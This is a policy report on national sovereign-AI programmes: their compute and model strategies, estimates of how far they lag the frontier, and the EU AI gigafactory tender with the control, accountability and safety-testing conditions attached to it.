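# National AI capacity programmes and their effects on safety, accountability and access to frontier systems

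## What is a national AI capacity programme, and what could it change?

A national AI capacity programme is a government-backed effort to build domestic computing power, data or models for artificial intelligence. Politicians usually call the aim "sovereign AI", which can mean anything from full self-sufficiency to control only over where a foreign model runs. According to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, the United States and China hold ninety percent of the computing power needed for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. A programme is one way for another country to depend less on them. It may also affect how safe the AI used in that country is, who is accountable for it, and whether the country can still use and test the best systems.

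A ministry that wants software to translate confidential files can rent a closed model, which means its staff send text to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and get an answer back without the ministry holding the model. It can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters (the weights), and run it on machines in the country. Or the state can pay for a national model, as Switzerland did with Apertus. The canton of Ticino then adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) puts Apertus below the frontier but reports that Ticino's version translates such documents better than Llama Scout, an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

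If the ministry rents access to a model, it usually gets the most capable option but has the least say over it. The developer can change the model or raise the price, and the developer's government can intervene, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy, but the ministry needs its own machines and staff to run it. It takes on safety work that the developer of a closed model would otherwise do, since anyone who holds the weights can train the safeguards out of them. A national model also gives the ministry a say over the training data and design, but it is usually less capable.

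### The AI stack

Every AI service depends on the layers of the AI stack: energy, chips, data centres, data, models and applications. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds talent, capital, research, governance and security, which it considers neglected in debates on sovereign AI. Most countries are strong in only some of these layers, and a country can own one layer and rent another.

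The model layer involves two kinds of computing, training and inference. Training produces the model's weights by running enormous amounts of data through a large cluster of chips. A South Korean consortium led by SK Telecom spent about 73 days on the main training run of its A.X K1 model, using between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, and it continues for as long as anybody uses the model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites analysts who place most of the economic value and nearly all of the legal exposure in inference, although most of the money governments announce is for training. A country that has secured inference can keep a service running through a diplomatic dispute, even if it has never trained a model.

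Developers can train a model from scratch, which creates new weights, or fine-tune an existing one by training it further on a smaller dataset, for example in a national language. A fine-tuned model inherits most of what the original learned. Singapore's SEA-LION project, which serves eleven Southeast Asian languages, has done both. According to *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024), the team trained its first models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, from scratch, then built the second version on Meta's Llama 3 and the third on Google's Gemma 2. Building on existing models is common, and CNAS counts 14 projects that use Llama among the 25 government-backed model projects whose base is known. CNAS also lists 21 models trained from scratch by June 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2024.

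"Sovereign AI" means different things to different governments. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) contrasts the European Union, which proposes to keep foreign cloud companies away from sensitive work, with Malaysia, which hosts both Amazon and Alibaba data centres so that it can leave either. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has offered a third meaning, in which a country adopts American technology now, under its own control and within its own borders, while the domestic developers its government promotes work on their own technology (*Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*). In Abu Dhabi's "Sovereign AI Cloud", Oracle runs the cloud platform and Nvidia supplies the chips.

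These claims concern different layers, and different kinds of control within a layer. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), drawing on Stanford researchers, distinguishes data sovereignty, which concerns whose law governs the data, from cloud sovereignty, which concerns where the machines are and who can access them. A country can have cloud sovereignty without much data sovereignty. Even a data centre on home soil can still depend on foreign suppliers. Scale AI, an American company with its own services to sell, points out that many advanced chips need continuing driver updates, security patches and licence servers from abroad. It seems more useful to ask, as Woodward and Rogoyski do, which capabilities a state controls, at which layer and at what cost.

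### How many programmes there are

The CNAS Sovereign AI Index contained one project in January 2023 and 184, across 67 countries, by August 2026 (its web page, updated that month, gives 185). Governments started 51 of them in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026. CNAS classes 80 percent of those 41 as infrastructure, meaning data centres, computing clusters or schemes that give researchers and companies time on them, and 5 percent as data projects.

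Projects are spread across many countries, but 40 percent of those countries have only one, while ten countries account for nearly 40 percent of all projects. Investment is more concentrated, with the United Arab Emirates and Japan together making up nearly two-thirds of the disclosed total. That share may be unreliable because the disclosed figures combine announced intentions with money already spent.

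What counts as a project matters too. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) sets three tests:

1. The government must give material support, shown both by a document (a law, a contract, a named place in an official strategy) and by a contribution such as money, land or computing time.
2. The project must have an explicit aim of treating domestic AI as a strategic asset for security, the economy, or language and culture.
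3. It must involve real investment in infrastructure, models or data. Where the budget is public, the floor is $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models and data.

To be included in the index, infrastructure must be located in the country or, for shared programmes, in the region. The index excludes the United States and China, as well as anything from before December 2022 that has not received new AI investment since. It also excludes contracts that mainly buy off-the-shelf commercial AI. A ministry that rents a closed model is therefore not counted, but one that spends $300,000 adapting an open-weight model for its national language could be.

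The index has two limits as evidence about safety. It counts projects once they are announced, even if no machines are running yet, and its entries record budget, hardware, licence and partners, but not whether anyone has tested the system or who is liable for it. Growth in infrastructure is also hard to interpret, because a data centre can serve a carefully tested foreign model as easily as an untested domestic one.

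### Why governments pay for them

The events of 2026 have strengthened continuity of supply as a motive more than any other, but it existed before then. Chavez found it in the documents of Japan's Fugaku language-model project and in a report by Australia's national science agency, which thought sovereign models might become necessary if foreign ones became too expensive or inaccessible, or changed abruptly.

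A second worry is foreign law. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows American authorities to compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data, including data stored abroad. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes growing concern about the act, even among allies, and cites a November 2025 Canadian government paper that warned of the risk to data held in Canada. Chinese law raises a similar concern because it requires companies to give the state access to data stored in China.

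Language and culture were the most common stated reason for building models in the projects that Chavez reviewed in 2024. His best example is a trial model that Taiwan's national academy released in 2023. When users asked it for the date of National Day, it gave China's, 1 October.

National programmes also have industrial aims. When Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, launched a state investment fund for AI companies, she argued that Britain must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker" (Kendall (2026), in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*). India ties its programme to development and living standards, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that India's sovereign AI sector has raised over $5.5 billion across 1,700 firms since 2024.

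Defence has become more prominent in Britain's public statements about AI. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announces the first contracts from a £180 million procurement programme. One is for a company that will help the Ministry of Defence run AI across its systems, including on the front line.

Another motive, according to the Atlantic Council, is that some governments think that, without global rules, they can hold an AI company accountable only if it has a physical presence in the country. The Council adds that each goal requires a different degree of domestic control, which is easy to overlook when one budget line is meant to serve them all. Fine-tuning a foreign model may be enough to support a neglected language. Protecting data from the US CLOUD Act requires an operator outside American jurisdiction, whatever model it runs. Neither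 measure does much for a country that fears losing its supply of chips.

### Safety, accountability and access as things to measure

Safety and control are different things, though claims about these programmes often conflate them. To assess safety, testers can measure how often a model helps with harmful requests in each language its public uses, how much effort it takes to bypass its safeguards, and what a successful attacker would gain. After deployment, a regulator can count serious incidents. A domestic model could do worse than a foreign one on all these measures while giving its government complete control.

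Accountability concerns who must answer to whom when something goes wrong, and with what consequence. In its discussion of the Gulf states, *Sovereign AI* (2025) offers sample targets of auditing 80 percent of high-risk systems each year and issuing a first notice to the public or the regulator within a set time after any material incident. It also proposes making grants and hosting conditional on documentation and, for high-risk uses, on audits for bias and safety. A country could meet the audit target even if its audits could not lead to a fine or a suspension. But it could at least check whether it had met these targets, which it could not do with a promise of "trustworthy AI".

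Access comes in two forms. *User access* is permission to use a model for one's own work, and its terms include the model version, the price and how much notice a customer gets before losing access. *Evaluator access* is permission to test a model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, and its terms include whether testing happens before release, how long it lasts and how much of the system's internals testers can examine.

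A joint assessment from July 2026 shows the difference between user access and evaluator access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and its American counterpart compared the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, with those of closed American models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the testers disabled the American models' system-level safeguards to see the most the models could do. Ordinary customers do not get that access. A country may therefore have excellent user access but no evaluator access, and buying more subscriptions will not change this. Anyone who can run an open-weight model can also test it, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and few institutions have the hardware to run it.

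### Two rival claims

Supporters of domestic capacity argue that it gives a state control and expertise. A state that holds the weights and the machines can keep its hospitals and ministries running whatever Washington or Beijing decides, and can inspect the system when it fails. Serious supporters don't claim that this will let a middle-sized country match the leaders. *Against Comparative Advantage* defends national models as an always-on fallback for countries that can rely neither on American closed systems nor on open-weight alternatives, but argues that access to the American frontier should remain the priority. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, likewise pairs domestic models below the frontier with various import deals. A fallback might also make a cut-off less likely by weakening the threat of one. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a June 2026 workshop,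 suggests such a deterrent effect.

According to the argument from expertise, people who have trained and run models are better able to judge a supplier's claims, write a sensible contract and staff a testing body. Chavez extends the argument to diplomacy, where a country that builds models joins the talks on AI rules as a developer with something at stake. If the argument from expertise is right, building even a mediocre national model could improve the oversight of every foreign model in the country. This part of the case most needs evidence, because engineers hired to ship a product do not automatically go on to test models for a public body.

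Opponents argue first that the money could be better spent elsewhere. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) warn in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* that domestic systems may fall short of international ones in performance, resilience and security, and that governments may end up with duplicate or stranded investments. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all sell AI abroad, donate to the two institutes behind that study, though the institutes deny any influence on the findings. On this view, a ministry that must use the national model may be less well protected than if it had rented an international one. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* warns instead about slow adoption, arguing that countries that fail to deploy AI at scale lose competitiveness and eventually some of their sovereignty.

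A less familiar objection concerns testing. Every additional model needs its own evaluation, and few people can do this well. If each country tests its own models by its own method, the results will not be comparable, and a weakness found in one country may go unnoticed in another. Tanner and colleagues expect fragmented standards if governments do not coordinate. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* proposes that Australia's new AI Safety Institute work with its counterparts in like-minded countries to evaluate models and recommend safeguards. The worry about attention also has some support. The Stanford FSI memo finds that debates on sovereignty mostly concern dependence, and that large cross-border dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological threats, have not been central to them. However, the memo summarises expert discussion, and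 nobody has shown that the programmes caused this neglect.

Both camps accept that hardly any country can own the whole stack. Woodward and Rogoyski agree partly with each camp. They recommend domestic inference and independent testing, but consider frontier training a diversion from things that would do more for security. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which jobs need frontier models. Ticino's translators can do without them, but a team that searches a power grid's software for flaws may need a model as good as the attackers have, which makes a domestic fallback a poor substitute for access to the best foreign model.

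## How close can domestic programmes come to the frontier?

A country that trains its own model from scratch will probably be one to several years behind the best American systems, depending on what share of a frontier budget it can spend and whether it keeps raising its spending. A country that adapts a foreign open-weight model can get closer, usually to within a year of them, but it relies on somebody else to release the next model. Either way, it will almost certainly depend on American chips.

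### What a frontier model takes

The cost of training a frontier model rises about 3.5-fold each year, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026. The computing power used in each run grows faster, about fivefold a year, partly because a dollar spent on chips buys 49 percent more performance each year. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. That figure covers a longer and slower period, so it understates the growth that a programme starting today has to match. The study also found that chips and staff were the largest costs for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. Woodward and Rogoyski put chips at roughly half to two-thirds of development cost and research staff at a quarter to half.

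Final training runs account for a minority of what developers spend on computing for research and development, according to a finding listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that presumably pays for serving customers, but most public budgets are still far smaller. CNAS finds that, outside a small group of big spenders, the disclosed total for all of a country's projects rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars.

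Isambard-AI, the British public supercomputer in Bristol, needs about 5 megawatts of power, while the largest American site has roughly 200 times as much.

| Site | Status | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, UK | Operating | 5 MW |
| EU gigafactory (100,000 chips) | Planned | 130–180 MW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, US | Operating | 824 MW |
| Colossus 2, US | Operating | 946 MW |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, US | Operating | 1,037 MW |

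The American figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI expects such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. The figures cover only the computing hardware, and a developer might use only part of a site for a training run. The gigafactory range is a consultancy's estimate, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, for any cluster of 100,000 chips.

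A gigafactory would compare well with the clusters of 2025. Colossus 2 has about 550,000 chips, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and Epoch AI estimates that their computing power equals that of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick. A gigafactory with 100,000 of the same chips would have the equivalent of about 270,000 H100s, slightly less than the largest data centre in the world had in June 2025, on Epoch AI's figures. But the computing power of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a gigafactory that opens in 2028 will compare much less well unless it uses newer chips.

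Europe could afford the hardware. The same consultancy prices a 100,000-chip cluster at $3–5 billion, whereas a one-gigawatt site costs about $38 billion up front and takes around two years to build. Keeping pace is harder, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year worldwide, and Europe would have to outpace that to raise its share of the world's AI computing capacity. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the European Commission's envoy for industrial AI, has proposed raising that share from under 5 percent to 15 percent by 2030, according to Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that a state can hire a frontier research workforce at national scale, so staff may limit countries with little existing capability more than money does.

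### What national models are built from

About 40 percent of the model projects that CNAS tracks now train from scratch, the highest share so far. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has at least 40 times as many.

South Korea's A.X K1 is one of the larger exceptions. It has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active at a time, and its developers trained it on about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so one pass through that text would take about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run, for the American model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 250 times as many.

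Most of the other projects fine-tune foreign open-weight models, three-fifths of which are American. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) lists Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Taiwan's TAIDE and Greece's Krikri among those built on Meta's Llama, and Bulgaria's BgGPT and Poland's PLLuM among those built wholly or partly on models from the French company Mistral. Chinese base models were rare before 2025, but CNAS now finds Alibaba's Qwen in projects in five countries. One is the United Arab Emirates, which released a Qwen-based model a few months after announcing a large data-centre project with American partners.

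A country that builds on open-weight models can improve its own model only as fast as its suppliers publish new ones. Chavez warned in the spring of 2026 that the supply might tighten, because Meta had judged its new Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release and Alibaba was signalling a more closed approach. The supply has continued so far, and Chinese developers released strong open-weight models such as Kimi K3 over the summer. If releases stopped, the country could keep using the models it had already downloaded, but they would fall behind newer ones.

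### Where the best models stand

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score. In the September 2026 figures from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

The strongest developer outside the United States and China is probably Mistral, which Chavez calls the closest thing to a frontier-class open-weight lab in the rest of the world, but it is still well behind the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing the April 2026 CNAS index, report that all fifty of the top-ranked models were American or Chinese, which puts Mistral's best model outside the top fifty. By August CNAS was writing that "virtually all" of the top-ranked models were American or Chinese, so there may have been an exception or two since. Snabe's report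 counts 59 advanced models from the United States, 35 from China and two from Europe (including Britain).

Open-weight models are much closer to the frontier. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best of them trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 points on the index. These two figures do not match well, because the frontier advances 14 points a year and would take about seven months to gain 8 points. Narrower tests also give lags closer to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of 6–7 months for cyber skills and about 7 months for reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture. An estimate of four to seven months therefore seems safer than four.

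Measuring a model's lag in months can obscure a large gap on a particular task. In the joint British and American assessment, Kimi K3 did not take full control of the target software in any of 41 tests, while the most capable closed models did so in about 20.

### A rough formula for the lag

A simple calculation shows how a programme's budget affects its distance from the frontier. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that spending on a frontier training run grows *r*-fold each year, and that better methods cut the computing power needed for a fixed capability *g*-fold each year. The effective computing power of a frontier run then grows by a factor of *r* × *g* a year. A programme with a fraction *f* of the frontier budget and the same methods gets *f* times as much. The frontier had that amount *L* years ago, where (*r* × *g*)^*L* = 1/*f*, so

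*L* = ln(1/*f*) / ln(*r* × *g*)

Epoch AI's cost trend gives *r* = 3.5. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research in which better algorithms halve the computing power needed about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold gain a year, so *g* is roughly 3. A programme with a tenth of a frontier budget then lags by 2.30 / 2.35, or about one year.

That result assumes the programme's budget also grows 3.5-fold a year. If the budget stays flat, *f* shrinks and the lag grows each year by ln(*r*) / ln(*r* × *g*), or about half a year.

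| Starting share of a frontier budget | Lag at the start | Lag after three years on a flat budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 months | 1.9 years |
| 10% | 1 year | 2.6 years |
| 1% | 2 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.1% | 2.9 years | 4.5 years |

The formula leaves out improvements in chip performance per dollar, which shorten the programme's lag slightly. If performance per dollar rises 49 percent a year for everyone, a programme with a tenth of the budget lags by about ten months instead of twelve. A country that cannot buy the newest chips loses some of this benefit.

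A lack of know-how, however, would leave a programme further behind than the formula suggests. The formula assumes the programme gets every new method as soon as the leaders have it, but companies keep many methods to themselves, and a new team will waste some of its runs. The result also depends on what *f* measures, because a programme that can pay for a tenth of one final run may have far less than a tenth of the money its rivals spend on the experiments that precede it.

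Data could lengthen or shorten a national programme's lag behind the frontier. Frontier developers can pay for material that the programme cannot, but the state may hold archives in its own language that nobody else has. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, shortens the lag because the programme gets some of the results of the larger training run without paying for it. Starting from an open-weight model shortens it further because the programme gets the finished weights.

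Real models show how much these omissions can matter. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026 after a run of about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Less than six months earlier, GPT-5 had scored 150 with an estimated eleven times as much computing. At *g* = 3, better methods would have reduced the computing needed by a factor of only 1.7 in that time. Grok 4, released a month before GPT-5, used far more computing than either and scored 147. Epoch AI labels the computing estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and the margins of error on the three scores overlap. Even so, a skilled team can evidently do much better than the formula suggests. Moonshot was already an experienced developer, however, and a newly assembled national team may not do as well.

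### What remains foreign after the money is spent

Building data centres at home often changes which American companies a country depends on without reducing their number. CNAS finds that Nvidia supplies 45 percent of the infrastructure projects it tracks, and American companies also provide servers and cloud platforms for many of them. More than three-fifths of projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between April and August 2026, which may partly reflect real independence and partly poor disclosure.

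Chips that a country owns should keep working for years, whereas a rented cloud service can stop overnight. But owned chips become outdated as newer ones improve. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 percent a year, a cluster bought today will have less than a third of the computing power that the same money would buy three years later. To keep its position, a country has to buy again from the same suppliers, and may need another export licence from the same government.

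Woodward and Rogoyski list dependencies that remain in several programmes. The UAE has accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. The EU will import the chips for its gigafactories, and European industry pays about twice the American price for electricity. India still needs foreign capital and chips. Even the United States and China rely on others for some of the machines and factories that make advanced chips.

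A country that trains a model from scratch owns the weights, so it does not need a foreign company to license them or to publish a successor. It still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than training a frontier model takes.

### Is last year's capability enough?

Supporters of national programmes can accept all this and reply that most public services do not need the best model. In autumn 2026, a model a year behind the frontier is roughly as capable as GPT-5, and a ministry that found GPT-5 good enough to summarise reports in 2025 has no obvious reason to find that quality inadequate now. Ticino's translators do well with a model far below the frontier, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect trailing models to handle much routine security work, such as sorting through logs. In The Straits Times' *EU envoy sounds alarm on Europe’s AI lag*, Snabe says the race is more about what companies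 do with AI than about who has the largest model, and that Europe's strengths are engineering and industrial data.

This seems right for stable tasks such as translation, but it is a stronger argument for running a model domestically than for training one. The best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, and a country can download them for free. Taken literally, the formula implies that a national programme would need between a quarter and almost half of a frontier budget to match them. Moonshot's record suggests that a very good team could do it with less. Even so, training a model from scratch needs some other justification, such as serving a neglected language, controlling the training data, or protecting against the possibility that foreign developers stop publishing weights.

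The case for settling for an older model is weaker for newer uses. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the Chinese open-weight model that caused a stir in January 2025, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks (those in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own) that companies pay Anthropic for. If this is right, in the summer of 2026 a government that settled for a model two years behind the frontier could have had a good translator but not a useful software agent.

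## What have European programmes built, and what safety conditions came with the money?

Public money in Europe has so far produced a set of supercomputers and the Swiss model Apertus. The much larger sites where the European Union hopes companies will train frontier models exist only as a call for tenders. The call sets strict rules on who controls the sites and their data, but neither its minimum requirements nor the legal article behind it obliges anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The EU leaves that to the AI Act, its general law on AI, which applies regardless of who pays for the computing.

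### What the EU has running

The EU's existing sites, called AI factories, are publicly funded supercomputing centres that give researchers and start-ups time on the machines. Yeni Şafak reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, counted 19 of them in November 2026. Some may be unfinished. The EU's supercomputing body said in July that it was overseeing the set-up of 19 factories, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026), an article on a German press-release portal. There are also 13 branch sites, which support small firms and start-ups free of charge.

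The EU and its member states buy supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). EuroHPC JU uses JUPITER, in Germany, as its benchmark for the most powerful existing AI factory. Its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) puts JUPITER's computing power at about 24,000 Nvidia H100s, roughly a sixtieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2. The preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) says the most advanced AI factories will develop "mainly middle-range AI models".

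The regulation therefore created a category of larger facilities, AI gigafactories, which can handle very large models from development to large-scale inference. The call for tenders opened on 30 July 2026 and is for up to seven gigafactories in two sizes.

| Per site | Medium (up to four) | Large (up to three) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum computing power at opening | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
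| Minimum after expansion | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| Power supply after expansion | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money for the opening phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money, if the next budget allows | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The call sets its minimum in H100-equivalents, so a site with more powerful chips needs fewer of them. Each chip at Colossus 2 is worth about 2.7 H100s, and a consortium could meet the requirement for a large site with around 37,000 of them. Together, all seven sites at their full minimum size would have the computing power of 600,000 H100s, or 40 percent of Colossus 2 as it stood in 2026. Bidders may build more than the minimum, and EuroHPC JU gives credit for scale when it scores bids. The required power supply of 150 megawatts also leaves room for growth, since it would run about 240,000 H100-equivalents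 if a site's chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2.

### How much of the €30 billion is committed

The Commission expects the seven sites to bring in more than €30 billion, with up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion from private investors. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, puts the amount the EU has committed at about €1 billion. This covers four medium sites at €100 million each and three large ones at €200 million each, all from the budget that ends in 2027. National governments must at least match it, which brings the firm public money to about €2 billion, or 7 percent of the expected €30 billion.

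A further €4 billion from the EU, and matching national money, depends on a long-term budget that the EU has yet to adopt. In November Yann LeCun, the economist Philippe Aghion and several technology executives asked for a dedicated AI allocation in that budget, according to Euronews' *Europe cannot 'sleep through the AI revolution'* (2026). The Commission first wanted to invest €20 billion, twice the present sum, according to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*. The €50 billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, put forward in November 2026, is still a proposal.

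Even the firm €2 billion is a promise to buy computing time later. The regulation allowed the EU either to pay for part of the hardware or to guarantee that it would buy computing time. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the tender uses the guarantee. Payments start when a site is ready to operate, which can be up to 18 months after the contract, and then continue for five years. Nobody had won a contract by the end of November 2026, so the public had not yet paid for any gigafactory computing time.

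This arrangement protects taxpayers fairly well, because a consortium that never opens its site gets nothing, but it requires private partners to raise the money first. EuroHPC JU estimates that each site will need at least €4–5 billion, and the EU's share cannot exceed 17 percent of what the consortium spends on computing infrastructure. To draw the full €1 billion for a large site, a consortium would have to spend about €5.9 billion on that infrastructure alone. Some sites will probably receive less than the maximum, and the €10 billion total may be too high.

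### Why the gigafactories are late

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the Commission had expected four or five groups to be interested in AI gigafactories but heard from 77, proposing 60 possible locations. Officials at one point aimed to choose the winners by the end of 2025, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). The call opened seven months after that date, with a deadline of 12 November 2026.

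In October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December. Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said no bids had arrived. That alone means little, since bidders for contracts this large have good reason to wait until the last week. The later extensions are more worrying. Medium-sized projects now have until 4 February 2027, and large ones until 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Virkkunen called the delay very regrettable and said member states had asked for it so they could arrange financing and contracts.

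A manager at České Radiokomunikace, which wants to build a Czech gigafactory, told Lupa.cz that another unexpected postponement did not look very professional. Virkkunen hopes projects can start within a year. If they start in November 2027 and take the full 18 months, the first sites will open in May 2029 at their smaller initial size.

### What a gigafactory could train

By a rough calculation, a fully built large site of the minimum size would need about 145 days to match the training run for Grok 4, which took some 5 × 10²⁶ operations. This assumes that each H100-equivalent does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the chip's theoretical peak, which gives 4 × 10¹⁹ a second for the whole site.

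Public customers would need longer, because they get only part of the site. The regulation ties public computing time to the public financial contribution. If the EU and a national government each paid for the equivalent of 17 percent, the same run would take about 14 months on their combined third of the machine. Under the tender, operators should gather public computing time into one block for very large training runs, but only on a "best-efforts basis".

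Grok 4 came out in 2025, so by 2029 a European training run of that size would probably be well behind the frontier, though better methods would make the resulting model much stronger than Grok 4. Von der Leyen presents the gigafactories as places where companies can train advanced models in Europe, which seems achievable.

### Who may use the machines

Public computing time is open to users in EU member states and in countries associated with certain EU programmes, including the research programme Horizon Europe. Switzerland and the United Kingdom are associated with Horizon Europe, so their researchers could qualify. Access is free for public bodies, small and growing companies working on their own innovations, and industrial users whose research has EU funding.

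Consortia sell the rest of the capacity commercially, under looser sovereignty rules. The tender lets large foreign cloud companies act as anchor customers, whose long contracts make a site financially viable. Open Future points out that the services these companies sell from a gigafactory may fall outside its sovereignty conditions. The EU could therefore help to finance sites that rely on the companies whose dominance it wants to reduce. This is a good objection, but without these customers, nobody may be able to afford to build the sites. EuroHPC JU also expects bidders to show how they will widen their customer base in Europe over time.

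The AI gigafactories will use American chips, at least at first. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* links these letters to the EU-US trade deal. Bidders may propose European-designed chips for the expansion phase if they consider the chips mature enough.

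### Conditions on control

EuroHPC JU sets rules on how gigafactories are controlled and operated. Each consortium must have a coordinator that Europeans own and control, with real authority over the project. Qualified staff must operate the critical systems from within the EU. Operational data must also stay in the EU, under the law of a member state and beyond the reach of foreign courts and security agencies. Within four years of opening, a site should be running a European-controlled software stack.

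Operators must also screen the people who ask to use any of the site's capacity, including capacity that a foreign cloud company has rented and resold. Foreign entities that might threaten the EU's interests or security can use the site only with the approval of a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that fund the site. The site also needs this body's approval before it changes owners or strategic purpose.

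Screening improves safety somewhat by making it harder for a hostile group to rent thousands of chips under a false name. But operators look for suspicious customers, so a respectable European start-up would pass easily even if the model it was training could help people attack a power grid.

The accountability rules have a similar emphasis. The company hosting a site must submit an audit report each year on how people used the EU's computing time. The hosting agreement can set out who is liable for running the facility, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has jurisdiction over disputes about it. These rules should make clear who is responsible for lost data or misused public money, but they do little for someone harmed by a model that a customer trained at the site.

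Spain's government could also face a conflict of interest. It belongs to a consortium that plans to bid for a gigafactory, along with the Catalan regional government, Banco Santander, ACS, Telefónica and Multiverse Computing. If the bid wins, Spain could be part-owner of the site, one of its customers and a member of the body that oversees it. Article 12b of the regulation, which sets the rules for gigafactories, asks for stronger conflict-of-interest safeguards when a consortium includes technology suppliers, but it does not mention governments in the same position.

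### Who checks the models?

The tender's minimum requirements cover sovereignty, energy and computing performance. Neither they nor Article 12b requires a consortium or its customers to test models for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards. The contracts with the winning consortia could still add such a requirement, since nobody has signed them yet.

The tender requires compliance with the AI Act and EU data protection law. The Commission has also assured the public more broadly that technologies developed at the sites would meet EU standards on safety, security and ethics, according to *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* (Avcioglu, 2026). Developers who sell their models in the EU must already obey the AI Act, so this adds little to their duties.

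The Act itself would cover most large training runs at a gigafactory. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. On the assumptions above, a training run using a large site at full size would pass that threshold in about three days, and one using a medium site in its opening phase would take less than two weeks.

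Smaller models can stay below the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. A model with 70 billion parameters would have to train on about 24 trillion tokens to reach it, and most national models have fewer parameters. For those models, a funding condition could require a safety test that the Act's systemic-risk rules do not.

Article 12b lets the EU give free computing time to European projects that develop "open-frontier AI models". The EU will choose the projects through an open competition, and in return developers must make the models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. The article does not require an outside evaluation first. This gap matters most for models whose weights become public, because nobody can recall downloaded weights. A competition rule that required testing before release would therefore be more useful than one that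 allowed it afterwards.

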